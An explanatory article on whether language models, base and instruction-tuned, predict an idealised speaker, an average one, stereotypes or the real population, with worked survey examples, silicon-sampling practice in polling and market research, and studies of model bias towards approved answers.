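# What language models predict about speakers: idealised, average or stereotyped

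## What it means for a language model to predict a speaker

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Since people wrote most of the text these models are trained on, predicting the next word often means predicting what a person would say, such as what a customer writes after "I am returning this because" or how a voter answers an interviewer's question about taxes. Some researchers now put survey questions to a model and treat its output as an estimate of how people would answer.

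Almost anyone might reply to a question about taxes, so the question alone does not settle whose reply the model should favour. The model might predict an *idealised speaker*. Linguists use the phrase for someone who has complete command of a language and never makes mistakes. In its normative sense, which matters more for surveys, it means someone who says and does what others approve of. The model might instead predict the actual population, making each answer as probable as it is common among real people. It might also predict a *stereotype*, attributing a group's supposed traits to its members more uniformly or more strongly than the facts warrant.

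### How a model comes to answer questions

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a single digit such as "3" is normally one token. The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Before the conversion, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Below 1, the most likely tokens become more likely and the rest less likely, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely token.

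Training begins with an enormous body of existing text. The training program runs the model on a passage, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. Researchers call a model with only this training a *base model*. It is trained to predict whatever people wrote, including errors and rudeness, which is one reason to expect the whole range of human answers from it and not only the best ones. A base model is awkward to use, however, because after a survey question it may produce an answer or may continue with the next question, as a questionnaire would.

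Developers therefore train the model further, to follow instructions and to give answers that people or an automatic grader prefer. This further training is called *post-training*, and it produces an *instruction-tuned model*. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) examines OLMo-2, a model family whose developers have released every stage. The base model first learns from example conversations with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of answers in which a grader preferred one (direct preference optimisation). The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers, for instance to mathematics problems, and training reinforces those that pass. The paper also examines Mistral-7B-v0.3, which had only supervised fine-tuning according to its public description.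 Because post-training differs between models, a finding about one instruction-tuned model may not hold for another.

Post-training changes what the model is trained to produce, from the continuation somebody wrote to the one a grader likes. This is the main reason to suspect that instruction-tuned models predict an idealised speaker. In *survey fine-tuning*, by contrast, researchers train a model on recorded human answers or choices so that its predictions match people better.

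### Persona prompts and silicon samples

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. A *persona prompt* instructs the model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as a 52-year-old Black woman who has a college degree, earns $60,000 and votes Democratic. *Silicon sampling* uses many model answers, usually to persona prompts, in place of answers from human survey respondents. The standard procedure comes from work by Argyle and colleagues in 2023.

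In a typical version, Jang and colleagues drew 100 personas from a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling body, using six traits: race, sex, age, education, income and party. They drew the traits jointly, so that combinations such as older Republicans without a degree appeared about as often as they did among Pew's respondents. They then had the model answer 100 survey questions as each persona, with a separate request for each question, and pooled the 100 answers to each question into an estimate for the population.

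The procedure assumes that each call works like an interview with one randomly chosen person who fits the description. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide this assumption into two parts. "Sample correspondence" is whether the personas resemble the target population. A prompt can supply age and ideology, but real people also differ in ways that no survey recorded. "Contextual correspondence" is whether a simulated person reacts to a scenario as a real person of the same description would. They suspect that contextual correspondence is easier to achieve, because the scenario's text provides what the simulated person must react to. Their own personas contain much more than six traits. Each includes survey questions with a respondent's answers, covering demographics, attitudes and personality, and a narrative summary of the whole.

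### Three ways to read off a prediction

The most direct way to get a model's distribution over the answers is to look at the *token probabilities*. The researcher ends the prompt where the answer should come and notes the probabilities of "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5". If these add up to 0.9 because some probability went to other tokens, dividing each by 0.9 gives a distribution over the five answers. This takes only one call and has no sampling noise. But the researcher needs access to the probabilities, and commercial services may reveal only some of them; Jang and colleagues worked with the top 20 tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o. If a model writes out reasoning before it answers, the probabilities also depend on that particular reasoning.

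*Repeated sampling* needs no such access. The researcher runs the same prompt many times and counts the answers. With 200 calls, as Jang and colleagues used in their controlled tests, the estimate for an answer with a true probability of 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. For a one-token answer, the counts approach the token probabilities as the number of calls grows, but only at temperature 1.

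A researcher can measure how much the answers for one persona vary by calling the model fifty times with that persona. One call with each of fifty personas mixes this variation with the differences between personas, so the pooled answers can look diverse even when the model would give the same answer every time it was given the same persona.

The third way is to ask for a *stated distribution*, for example by asking what percentage of American adults would choose each option. In the version that Jang and colleagues tested, one call without any persona returns a probability for each answer. This output is a claim about a population, whereas a sampled answer imitates one member of it. A person can know that 40% of the neighbours oppose a plan and still support it every time a pollster calls. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models could accurately describe distributions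 that they could not sample from. The same model may therefore match the population by one method and a single speaker by another, so a study that reports "the model's answer" without saying how it was obtained omits essential information.

### One question, several speakers

Suppose a city asks its residents whether to close the centre to cars, on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). Answers 1 and 5 each get 40% of the responses, and 3 gets the remaining 20%. Suppose also that people feel they ought to answer 5.

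A model of the population reproduces the 40/20/40 split. An *average speaker*, an imagined person who gives the mean answer, says 3 every time. Only a fifth of the residents give that answer, though the average speaker is easy to confuse with the population distribution. An idealised speaker says 5 every time.

The idealised speaker's mean answer is 5.0 and the true mean is 3.0, so comparing means is enough to tell the idealised speaker from the real ones. The average speaker's mean is exactly right, so detecting the average speaker requires a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation, which is 1.79 for the real answers and 0 for anyone who always gives the same answer.

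Another common measure of spread is *entropy*, which depends only on how evenly the answers fall across the options. With p(i) for the share of people who give answer i, and leaving out answers that nobody gives, the formula is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

The city's entropy is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 1.52 bits. With five options, entropy ranges from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 2.32 bits, when all five answers are equally common. Entropy does not depend on where the answers fall on the scale. If the same 40/20/40 split fell on 2, 3 and 4, entropy would still be 1.52 bits, but the standard deviation would halve.

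To compare two whole distributions, P and Q, researchers often use *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the idealised speaker it is ½ (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 0.6, so 60% of the answers would have to move to a different option for the two distributions to match. The average speaker does worse, at 0.8, even though its mean is exactly right. The measure ignores the numerical values of the options, so matching the mean does not reduce the distance, and a model that always answers 3 is wrong about most residents because few of them choose 3.

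Now divide the residents into two equal groups, drivers and cyclists. The drivers split 50/20/30 over the answers 1, 3 and 5, and the cyclists 30/20/50. Together they give the same 40/20/40 as before. A stereotyped driver always says 1 and a stereotyped cyclist always says 5, although 30% of the real drivers favour the closure as strongly as anyone can. (A stereotype need not be this extreme. A model that gave drivers a split of 70/20/10 would also be stereotyping them.)

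| What the model predicts | Drivers | Cyclists | Mean, all residents | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) | TV distance from all residents | Gap between group means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The residents as they are | 50/20/30 | 30/20/50 | 3.0 | 1.79 | 1.52 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The city-wide split for everyone | 40/20/40 | 40/20/40 | 3.0 | 1.79 | 1.52 | 0 | 0 |
| An average speaker | all 3 | all 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
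| An idealised speaker | all 5 | all 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Two stereotypes | all 1 | all 5 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Across all residents together, the stereotyped answers match the real ones fairly well. Their mean is correct, their standard deviation is only a little too high, and their distance from the true distribution is 0.2, far smaller than for either single speaker. The error appears only when the groups are compared. The real group means are 2.6 and 3.4, a gap of 0.8, while the stereotyped means are four points apart. The *between-group share*, the part of all variation in answers that group membership accounts for, is 100% among the stereotypes but only 5% among the real residents, because drivers disagree with one another nearly as much as they disagree with cyclists. A model can also make the opposite error. In the second row of the table, the city-wide distribution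 is perfect but the groups do not differ at all.

Some people use "average speaker" to mean someone who always gives the most common answer, not the mean one. The most common answer is 1 among drivers and 5 among cyclists. A model that estimated both groups' answers perfectly would therefore produce the stereotypes in the last row if it returned the most likely answer for each persona. Sampled answers alone are not enough to distinguish this model from one whose estimate of drivers' answers is itself stereotyped, but the other readings may be. If the token probabilities for a driver are 50/20/30, the model's estimate is accurate and the distortion comes from how the answer is picked.

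The example also simplifies by stipulating the approved answer. With real data, a researcher has to establish that answer separately, before looking at the model's output; otherwise any lopsided result can be mistaken for an ideal. Questions on which nearly everyone already gives the approved answer don't help distinguish an idealised speaker from the population, because their answers would be almost the same.

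### Silicon sampling in 2026

These predictions matter outside the laboratory because people rely on them. By October 2026, the computer scientist Ben Recht, a sceptic, had counted several start-ups and hundreds of research papers devoted to the practice. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast, a question most users of the practice skip. Someone forecasting an election can use any model that works and check its forecast against the vote count, but someone measuring what people think today has no such count to check against.

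Academic researchers have used language models to screen experiments before paying for human participants. Zhu and colleagues simulated three earlier experiments on foreign-policy judgment, including one in which participants choose a response to an epidemic after reading about either lives saved or lives lost. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the simulated participants reproduced the human pattern of effects in all three experiments when they decided alone. When they deliberated in groups, the effect was in the same direction as among humans in five of six comparisons. Screening experiments is less demanding than estimating how many people hold a view. A model's lean towards approved answers would bias that estimate, but it doesn't affect a comparison between two versions of a scenario if the lean is the same in both.

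Pollsters need that estimate but are wary of getting it from language models. Gallup has gone further than most. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter describe simulated respondents that Gallup and the company Simile built from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's US panel, starting in autumn 2025. They see possible uses in testing draft questions and modelling hard-to-reach groups. Early results for the general population were close enough to human answers, particularly on topics near those of the interviews, for the work to continue, but Gallup rules out using simulated responses for its published population estimates.

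The Pew Research Center experiments with AI estimates of survey answers but does not report them as public opinion. In a Pew *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, says studies have found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. These are errors of contrast, location and spread, respectively. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that Pew's own large test also produced poor estimates of the public mood, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

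*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examines whether silicon samples can mimic respondents in pre-election polls for the US midterms of November 2026. Political campaigns have their own version, the simulated focus group, which Karpas discusses with Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026). 50+1, a site that averages polls, excludes synthetic ones. A real poll has a finite number of respondents and therefore a measurable uncertainty, and different firms make partly different mistakes, which averaging reduces. Synthetic results lack these properties. For example, ten thousand calls to a model that always returns 3 would yield a tiny margin of error around a badly wrong distribution.

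Retailers and manufacturers ask simulated customers about products. Gizmodo, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the pharmacy chain CVS has questioned Simile's simulated people about pet medicine and plans to ask 100,000 of them about store layouts and new product designs. The online literature table *synthetic respondents* lists a 2025 study of personal-care products in which simulated consumers ranked the products with 90% of the reliability that humans show when they take the same test twice. But their answers varied too little to measure how much people liked any one product. This may not matter to a firm that only wants to know which of ten toothpastes to develop, but it should matter to one that wants to know how many people will dislike the toothpaste it picks.

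Survey researchers have begun to set rules for synthetic responses. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) judged these responses still relatively uncommon in surveys, and warned that using them beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work or exploration poses particularly serious risks to validity (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*). A month later, AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Under the amended code, researchers should not use the words "poll" and "survey" for AI-created data, and they must disclose how they generated any such responses.

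## The view that models predict an idealised speaker

The linguistic and normative senses of "idealised speaker" need separate evidence. The linguist's ideal speaker has perfect grammar but may still lie, swear and insult people. Likewise, a model could write flawless English and still predict accurately how many people cheat on their taxes.

### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky introduced the *ideal speaker-listener* in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). This imaginary person belongs to a completely uniform speech community, knows its language perfectly, and never gets distracted or loses track of a sentence. Chomsky wanted to separate *competence*, what speakers know about their language, from *performance*, what they say on a given occasion. Someone who says "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" still knows how English verbs work but lost track of the subject, and would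 probably correct the sentence on hearing it played back. Chomsky held that linguistics should study competence and treat such slips as noise.

A language model learns from performance, since its training text contains whatever people wrote. The computational linguist Marco Baroni argued in 2022 that it nevertheless ends up with something like competence. *Modelling Language* (Grindrod 2024) quotes his claim that a network trained on one language is a grammar, which can predict whether a sentence "is acceptable to an idealized speaker of the language". Baroni also holds that the network's design, before any training, amounts to a general theory of which grammars are possible.

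The philosopher Gabe Dupre objected in 2021 that models learn the wrong thing. "You're going where?" and "Had lunch at Franky's earlier" are ordinary English, but many theorists of syntax set such sentences aside as learned exceptions, because a grammar that covered them would be far more complicated. Training on text does not lead a model to set them aside. Dupre also doubted that a model trained to predict one word after another could recover the nested structures that linguists posit. Grindrod thinks this point faces a problem, because Manning and colleagues showed in 2020 that the grammatical relations between words can be extracted from a network's internal numbers. Dupre's remaining argument, which is harder to answer with an experiment, is that a theory of the human language faculty has to fit what is known about other languages, the brain and evolution, while a model's training imposes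 no such requirement.

Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, accept part of the objection, that a sentence's probability does not measure its grammaticality. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more likely because its words are more common. But linguists have always inferred competence from performance by comparing people's reactions to carefully matched sentences, and Futrell and Mahowald see no reason why this method should fail for a network. For example, one can compare the probabilities a model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The context is identical, so plausibility cannot explain the difference, and a larger set of sentences can control for how common each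 verb is. GPT-2 favours the correct verb in all but a few cases, while people get it right in 85% of such sentences, according to the figure that Futrell and Mahowald cite.

It is tempting to conclude that GPT-2 has become the ideal speaker, with better grammar than the people it learned from. The test doesn't show that. Suppose a model gave "are" a probability of 85% and "is" 15%. It would reproduce human slips exactly, and it would still score full marks, because the test only asks which verb is more probable. To find out whether a model predicts errors as often as people make them, a researcher has to look at the size of the probabilities as well as their order. Baroni may therefore be right that a network can sort acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, while the same network's samples contain as many mistakes as its training text. (Grindrod sidesteps the quarrel over competence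 by treating a model as a description of a community's language and not of anyone's mind.)

### A standard that few people speak

Chomsky's ideal speaker lives in a community where everyone talks alike, but real English speakers vary. Standard English, the variety that schools and newspapers treat as correct, is a minority dialect in speech. The sociolinguist Peter Trudgill estimated in 1999 that only about 12 to 15% of people in Britain speak it natively. Many more write it, because teachers and editors insist on it. Standard English is therefore far more common in the text used to train models than in speech in most British towns.

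Sociolinguists use the term *standard language ideology* for the belief that one variety is the real language and the others are faulty versions of it. They complain that language models make the standard variety the default. Eve Fleisig and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2024 with messages in ten varieties of English, including Nigerian, Indian and African American English. The replies kept far more features of standard American English than of any non-standard variety.

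This is idealisation in the linguistic sense, but the ideal comes from the selection of the text. A model could match its training data perfectly and still not write as most people talk. The bias concerns what a model writes when nothing in the prompt suggests another way of writing, and a base model given three paragraphs of Scots will probably continue in Scots. Dialect hardly matters for a survey answer between 1 and 5, but it matters more for open questions, where a silicon sample of Glasgow may contain no answers written as a Glaswegian would write them.

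### What people call normal

The normative sense of "ideal" has a history in psychology that begins with *Normality: Part descriptive, part prescriptive* (2017). In it, Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe found that the amount of something people call normal tends to lie between the amount they think average and the amount they think ideal. For example, someone who believes that the average person watches four hours of television a day and ought to watch two might call three hours normal.

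Bear and other colleagues followed this in 2020 with *What comes to mind?*, an experiment on 1,200 people. Each participant saw 100 amounts, in minutes, of an invented activity called "flubbing", each with a health grade from A+ to D−. Large amounts earned the best grades for some participants and small amounts for others, while for the rest the best amount was 50 minutes. Participants then gave the first number of minutes that came to mind. They named numbers well above their own estimates of the average when more was better, and well below when less was better. When 50 minutes was best, the numbers they named did not differ from their estimates.

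The formula that fitted the answers best multiplies how common an amount is by a term that grows with its value:

P(x) ∝ p(x) × e^v(x)

Here p(x) is the share of cases in which the amount x occurs, and v(x) is how good that amount is. The residents asked about closing the city centre to cars split 40/20/40 over the answers 1, 3 and 5. If those answers have values of 0, 0.5 and 1, the formula turns the split into 22/18/60 and raises the mean from 3 to 3.76. The new split's total variation distance from the original is 0.2, against 0.6 for the idealised speaker who always says 5. So a model that worked exactly as people do in this experiment would predict the population with a lean towards approved answers, rather than an idealised speaker.

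When people think of a familiar quantity, the number that comes to mind is also usually shifted from the average towards the ideal. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) repeats the work on language models and reprints the human answers to 39 questions. People put average television viewing at 3.38 hours a day and the ideal at 1.63, and the number that came to mind was 2.87. The number fell on the ideal side of the average in 28 of the 39 cases. One exception was weekend drinks for a member of a college fraternity. People put the average at 11 and the ideal at 7, but nearly 16 came to mind, which looks more like a stereotype than an ideal.

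### Averages, ideals and samples

*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that models lean towards ideals. It first appeared in 2024, was revised in April 2025 and was presented that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

For each of 500 quantities, the group put three prompts to GPT-4 in separate conversations. One asked for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, and another for the ideal number. The third, the sample prompt, asked only for "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day", leaving open which number that should be. With A for the average, I for the ideal and S for the sample, the measure of the lean is

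(A − S) × sign(A − I) / |A − I|

The sign term makes the result positive when the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal, and negative when it is on the other side. Dividing by the distance between the average and the ideal puts every quantity on one scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is the ideal. A result above 1 means that the sample is beyond the ideal. If the average is 3.5 hours of television, the ideal is 2 and the sample is 2.5, the result is 1/1.5, or 0.67, so the sample is two thirds of the way from the average to the ideal.

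The group ran each prompt ten times and averaged the answers. Prompts failed for 10 quantities, and for another 46 the average and the ideal were equal. Of the remaining 444, the sample fell on the ideal side of the average in 304, or 68%. If each side were equally likely, a result this lopsided would almost never occur.

Base models also showed the lean. In five pairs of Llama models from Meta, 54% to 73% of the base versions' samples fell on the ideal side, and post-training raised that share by 3 to 11 percentage points in every pair. Only the smallest base model's result was compatible with chance. The group concludes that the lean begins in the original training and that post-training strengthens it. If that is right, the usual suspicion that graders taught instruction-tuned models to give approved answers explains only part of the effect. Measured from the 50% expected by chance, post-training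 accounts for about a third of the lean across the five pairs, and at least half in two of them. Researchers have since compared base and instruction-tuned models on economic games, where recorded human choices provide a better standard. On the project's web page, also titled *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the group still lists the source of the ideals as an open question.

The ideal here is the model's own stated ideal, which sometimes differs from the human one. GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for 19 of the quantities in the human study, whereas the human ideal was zero for only one. People put the ideal share of high-school students who drink underage at about 14%, perhaps because some of them thought a little drinking was harmless, or because averaging many people's answers rarely produces a zero. Across quantities, the model's lean did not correlate with the human lean (−0.02).

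### Why so many samples were close to 3

The less interesting explanation for that missing correlation is that GPT-4 gave similar small numbers as samples for most questions, whatever the quantity. The April 2025 revision includes its individual answers to the questions from the human study. GPT-4 sensibly put the average daily intake at 2,400 calories and the ideal at 2,000, but then gave a sample of 3.7 calories. It put the average amount that people cheat on their taxes at $508 and gave a sample of $2.88. Of the 36 samples in this run, 28 lay between 2 and 5, although the averages ranged from about half a computer crash a week to 2,400 calories a day. With the temperature at 0, its answer was exactly 3 for 30 of the 40 questions and exactly 2 for another seven.

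If a model tended to give small numbers, many of its answers would look like ideals. Most of the stated ideals are below the average, and many are zero, so a small number usually falls on the ideal side, whatever the reason for it. The 3.7 calories count as a success for the theory, with a score of almost 6, although a person who followed that ideal would starve. In the run at temperature 0, the average and the ideal differ for 33 questions. A program that answered 3 to all of them would fall on the ideal side 24 times, or 73%, which is higher than GPT-4's 68% on the full set and enough to pass the group's statistical test.

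The two explanations predict opposite movements on ten of the 36 questions. Where the average is well above 3 and the ideal is higher still, as for servings of vegetables, an ideal should pull the sample up and the habit should pull it down. Where the average is below 3 and the ideal is zero, as for parking tickets, an ideal should pull the sample down and the habit should pull it up. On all ten questions, GPT-4's samples moved away from the ideal, with fewer vegetables, less sleep and less exercise than average, and more parking tickets and computer crashes. The habit therefore explains the direction of the samples on these questions, and the ideal does not.

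A likely reason for the habit is that models can describe a distribution better than they can sample from it. Jang and colleagues found this gap, which is already visible in the token scores. GPT-4's answers fit this explanation well. It could describe calorie intake, but when asked for one example, it overused a particular digit.

The wording of the prompts may have contributed. The listed prompts for the average refer to the hours of television a person "watches", but those for the sample refer to hours "for a person to watch", which is the wording of the prompts for the ideal without the word "ideal". That sounds like a request for advice. Even a perfect sampler could have given answers on the ideal side of the average for some questions. For example, a few drivers get most of the parking tickets, so most drivers get fewer than the average, and fewer is better. Averaging ten answers reduces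 this effect but doesn't remove it.

This doesn't prove that a habit of giving small numbers produced the 304 out of 444, since the larger set covers many other topics and the paper's example of a sample prompt uses the neutral "watches". But counting which side each sample fell on cannot rule it out. The conference abstract repeats the general claim that samples drift towards ideals across real-world domains. Supporting that claim would require the same check on all those of the 444 quantities where the habit and the ideal would move the answer in opposite directions.

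### An invented hobby

The better evidence comes from an invented quantity, about which GPT-4 could have no learned expectations. Sivaprasad and colleagues adapted the flubbing study by making up a hobby called "glubbing". In the prompt, they listed the hours that 100 people spent on it, without specifying whether these were daily or weekly. The hours were drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, and each number had a grade. More hours earned better grades in one condition and fewer hours did in another, while in the control condition the best grade went to the mean. They then asked GPT-4 for a sample number of hours. They ran each condition 100 times and repeated the experiment with a two-peaked distribution. In separate runs, they asked for the average to check that GPT-4 could work it out.

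| Best grades go to | Average given | Sample | Sample, two-peaked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.94 | 46.72 | 47.43 |
| Fewer hours | 44.99 | 36.50 | 41.26 |
| Hours near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 | 44.95 |

GPT-4's samples depend on what the prompt presents as good. A bias toward small numbers cannot explain the results, because the control samples are close to 45 and the samples rise when high numbers are good. A skewed distribution cannot explain them either, because the bell curve is symmetrical. When the group removed the grades or assigned them at random, the samples no longer differed from the listed numbers.

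The sample moved only part of the way from the average to the ideal, whereas an idealised speaker would have gone the whole way. In the condition that rewarded more hours, an A+ required about 80 hours, and the sample covered roughly a twentieth of the distance. In the opposite condition, an A+ began at about 23 hours, and the sample covered a little over a third. The difference between the two conditions is also unstable. With a mean of 445 hours, the sample rose by 44 when more was better and fell by only 3 when less was better.

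The full prompts also contain more than grades. In one, doctors advise their patients to glub as much as possible; in the other, they warn of serious health risks. After this introduction, a model might treat a request to pick a number as a request to recommend one. The group tried a dozen other phrasings, which weakens this objection. When the prompt told GPT-4 to make sure the sample followed the distribution, the samples still averaged 47.8 in one condition and 42.9 in the other. When the prompt explicitly said not to go higher than was likely, the sample stayed at 47.

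Llama-3-70b and GPT-3.5 behaved much like GPT-4, but other models were less regular. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, leaned strongly upwards, to 54, when more was better, but it also leaned slightly upwards when less was better, which is the wrong direction. The smallest Llama model leaned only downwards. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment would be easy to repeat on current ones.

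Two further tests in the same paper are closer to practical use. In one, the group gave GPT-4 the role of a doctor and 35 lists of symptoms, and asked how many weeks each patient would need to recover. The sample fell on the ideal side of the average in 26 of the 35 cases, which usually meant a quicker recovery. Sivaprasad and colleagues see a risk to patients in this, but some of the differences are tiny. For both heart attack and stroke symptoms, the average was 12.5 weeks and the ideal and the sample were both 12, so GPT-4 may only have rounded one answer and not the other.

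The other test used Bear and Knobe's material on kinds of things, such as teachers, dogs and holidays. GPT-4 rated short descriptions for how average they were, how ideal, and how good an example of the kind. One described a high-school teacher who captivates every class and gets the students into good colleges almost single-handedly. GPT-4 rated this teacher 1 out of 7 as average, 7 as ideal, and 6.7 as an example of a high-school teacher. For 39 of the 46 descriptions, the example rating fell on the ideal side. People's ratings lean in a similar way, and in this test the model's lean did correlate somewhat with theirs (0.33). No favourite digit is involved, so this result supports the theory better than the calorie question does. However, the test concerns judgments about examples, and a model could judge the brilliant teacher a fine example of the profession without predicting that a randomly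 chosen school employs one.

### Rational choosers and agreeable groups

Some answers are approved because they are rational, rather than moral or healthy. For example, a person who maximises expected value would choose a coin toss that pays £220 or nothing, worth £110 on average, over a certain £100, but many people take the £100. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus both to choose between gambles as a person would and to predict what people had chosen. They compared the answers with a large set of recorded human choices. In both tasks, the models' answers followed expected value more closely than the human choices did.

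A model that only reproduced people's typical choices should not predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. Liu and colleagues found a possible explanation in a different dataset, in which people watch someone choose and infer what that person wants. The models' inferences correlated highly with human ones, because people also overestimate how rational others are. Much writing about people explains their behaviour, so the models may have learned accurately how people explain one another's behaviour and less accurately how people behave.

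Models have more opportunity to idealise speakers in a conversation than in a choice between two gambles. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) simulated chat rooms in which up to eight people, each with a social role, discussed a topic. They used eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families and compared the transcripts with human chats from two public datasets. The simulated conversations were more positive than the human ones, and each message was more similar to the one before it. This similarity increased as a conversation went on. For example, if someone mentioned a park in the first message, the others kept talking about the park, picnics and relaxing, whereas a human group would probably have changed the subject.

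Bian and colleagues attribute all this to social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in a good light. That explains the cheerful tone better than the repetition, since few people would consider eight speakers agreeing about a park an ideal conversation. The repetition could come from the same narrowness that made GPT-4 answer 3 to everything. The researchers found a possible source of both the tone and the repetition in preference training data. In two datasets of the kind that developers use for this training, the preferred responses tended to be more positive and more repetitive. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, repeated themselves slightly less than the other models, though still more than people.

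The comparison probably understates the difference in tone, because the human chats are between strangers whom researchers paid to talk. Such people are likely to be more polite than a family having an argument.

The same study examined which people the models invented when asked to fill a chat room. Professionals, such as engineers, doctors and teachers, made up between 27% and 62% of the invented roles, depending on the model, but are 10.4% of the world's workforce according to the International Labour Organization. Farm workers, fishers, labourers and others in elementary jobs are 40% of the workforce, yet they were at most 6.4% of the roles. Bian and colleagues also counted how often occupations appear in Google's collection of digitised books, where professionals account for 52% of all mentions and farm and elementary workers for 1.7%. By that standard, most of what looks like idealisation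 is ordinary prediction from text, and DeepSeek Reasoner, the model with the fewest professionals, has only about half the share of professionals found in the books.

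## The view that models predict the population

A model that invents too many doctors because books mention too many doctors is reproducing the proportions in its training text rather than idealising anyone. On the population view, language models do this in general, giving each answer roughly the probability it has among the people who wrote the text. The best argument for the view comes from the way base models learn.

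### Why training rewards the right proportions

During training, the program scores each prediction by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token 50%, the loss is 1 bit. At 25% it is 2 bits, and at 1% it is 6.6 bits. Suppose that the same context occurs many times and that token x follows it in a share q(x) of cases. If the model gives x the probability p(x), the expected loss is

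L = −Σ q(x) log₂ p(x)

This is the sum of two parts:

L = −Σ q(x) log₂ q(x) + Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

The left-hand part is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. The right-hand part, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on the model and is never negative. The proof uses the fact that ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Putting p(x)/q(x) in place of z, and summing over the tokens that occur in the data, gives

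Σ q(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) − Σ q(x) ≤ 0

Turning the fraction upside down reverses the sign, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only when p(x) = q(x) for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution matches the data's.

Take the residents who split 40/20/40 over the answers 1, 3 and 5 when the city asked about closing the centre to cars. A model that gives exactly this split has an expected loss of 1.52 bits. One that puts 98% on the mean answer, 3, and spreads the rest evenly over the other four has a loss of 6.12 bits. Putting the 98% on the approved answer, 5, costs 4.60. Training strongly discourages both. (A scoring rule based on squared error would be different. A program that had to name one number, and lost the square of its error, would do best by answering 3.)

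Slight distortions raise the loss much less. The 22/18/60 split, which leans towards the approved answer as people's spontaneous answers do, has a loss of 1.66 bits, only 0.14 above the minimum. A base model could therefore have close to the minimum loss and still lean towards the approved answer.

The proof also assumes that the same context recurs in the training text. Most passages longer than a few words occur only once, so the model must use similar passages to estimate how often each continuation would follow. The proof doesn't guarantee that this estimate is good. It also applies only to base models sampled at temperature 1. Preference training rewards the responses that graders like, however common or rare they were in the original text.

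### A mixture of speakers

A model rarely has a label telling it who wrote a passage, but the passage itself contains clues. If t stands for a type of speaker and c for the context so far, the best prediction of the next word x is a weighted sum:

P(x | c) = Σ P(t | c) × P(x | t, c)

The predicted probability of a word is the average of the probabilities that each type of writer would use it, weighted by how likely it is that this type is writing. By Bayes' rule, the weight P(t | c) is proportional to P(t) × P(c | t), where P(t) is how common type t is in the text and P(c | t) is how likely that type is to have written the context c.

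Suppose the text comes equally from coastal speakers, who call a fizzy drink "soda" 90% of the time, and inland speakers, who call it "soda" 10% of the time and "pop" otherwise. With no clues about the speaker, the predicted probability of "soda" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. If the passage contains the phrase "down the shore", which coastal speakers are three times as likely to use, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the prediction rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

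The starting figure of 0.50 matches neither kind of speaker, so a researcher who looks only at single answers cannot tell whether the model is predicting a mixed population or one average speaker. A second drink in the same passage shows the difference. If the model is predicting the population and the writer has already used "soda" once, with no other clues, the coastal weight is 0.9 and the probability of another "soda" is 0.82. For an average speaker who tosses a coin each time, the probability would still be 0.50.

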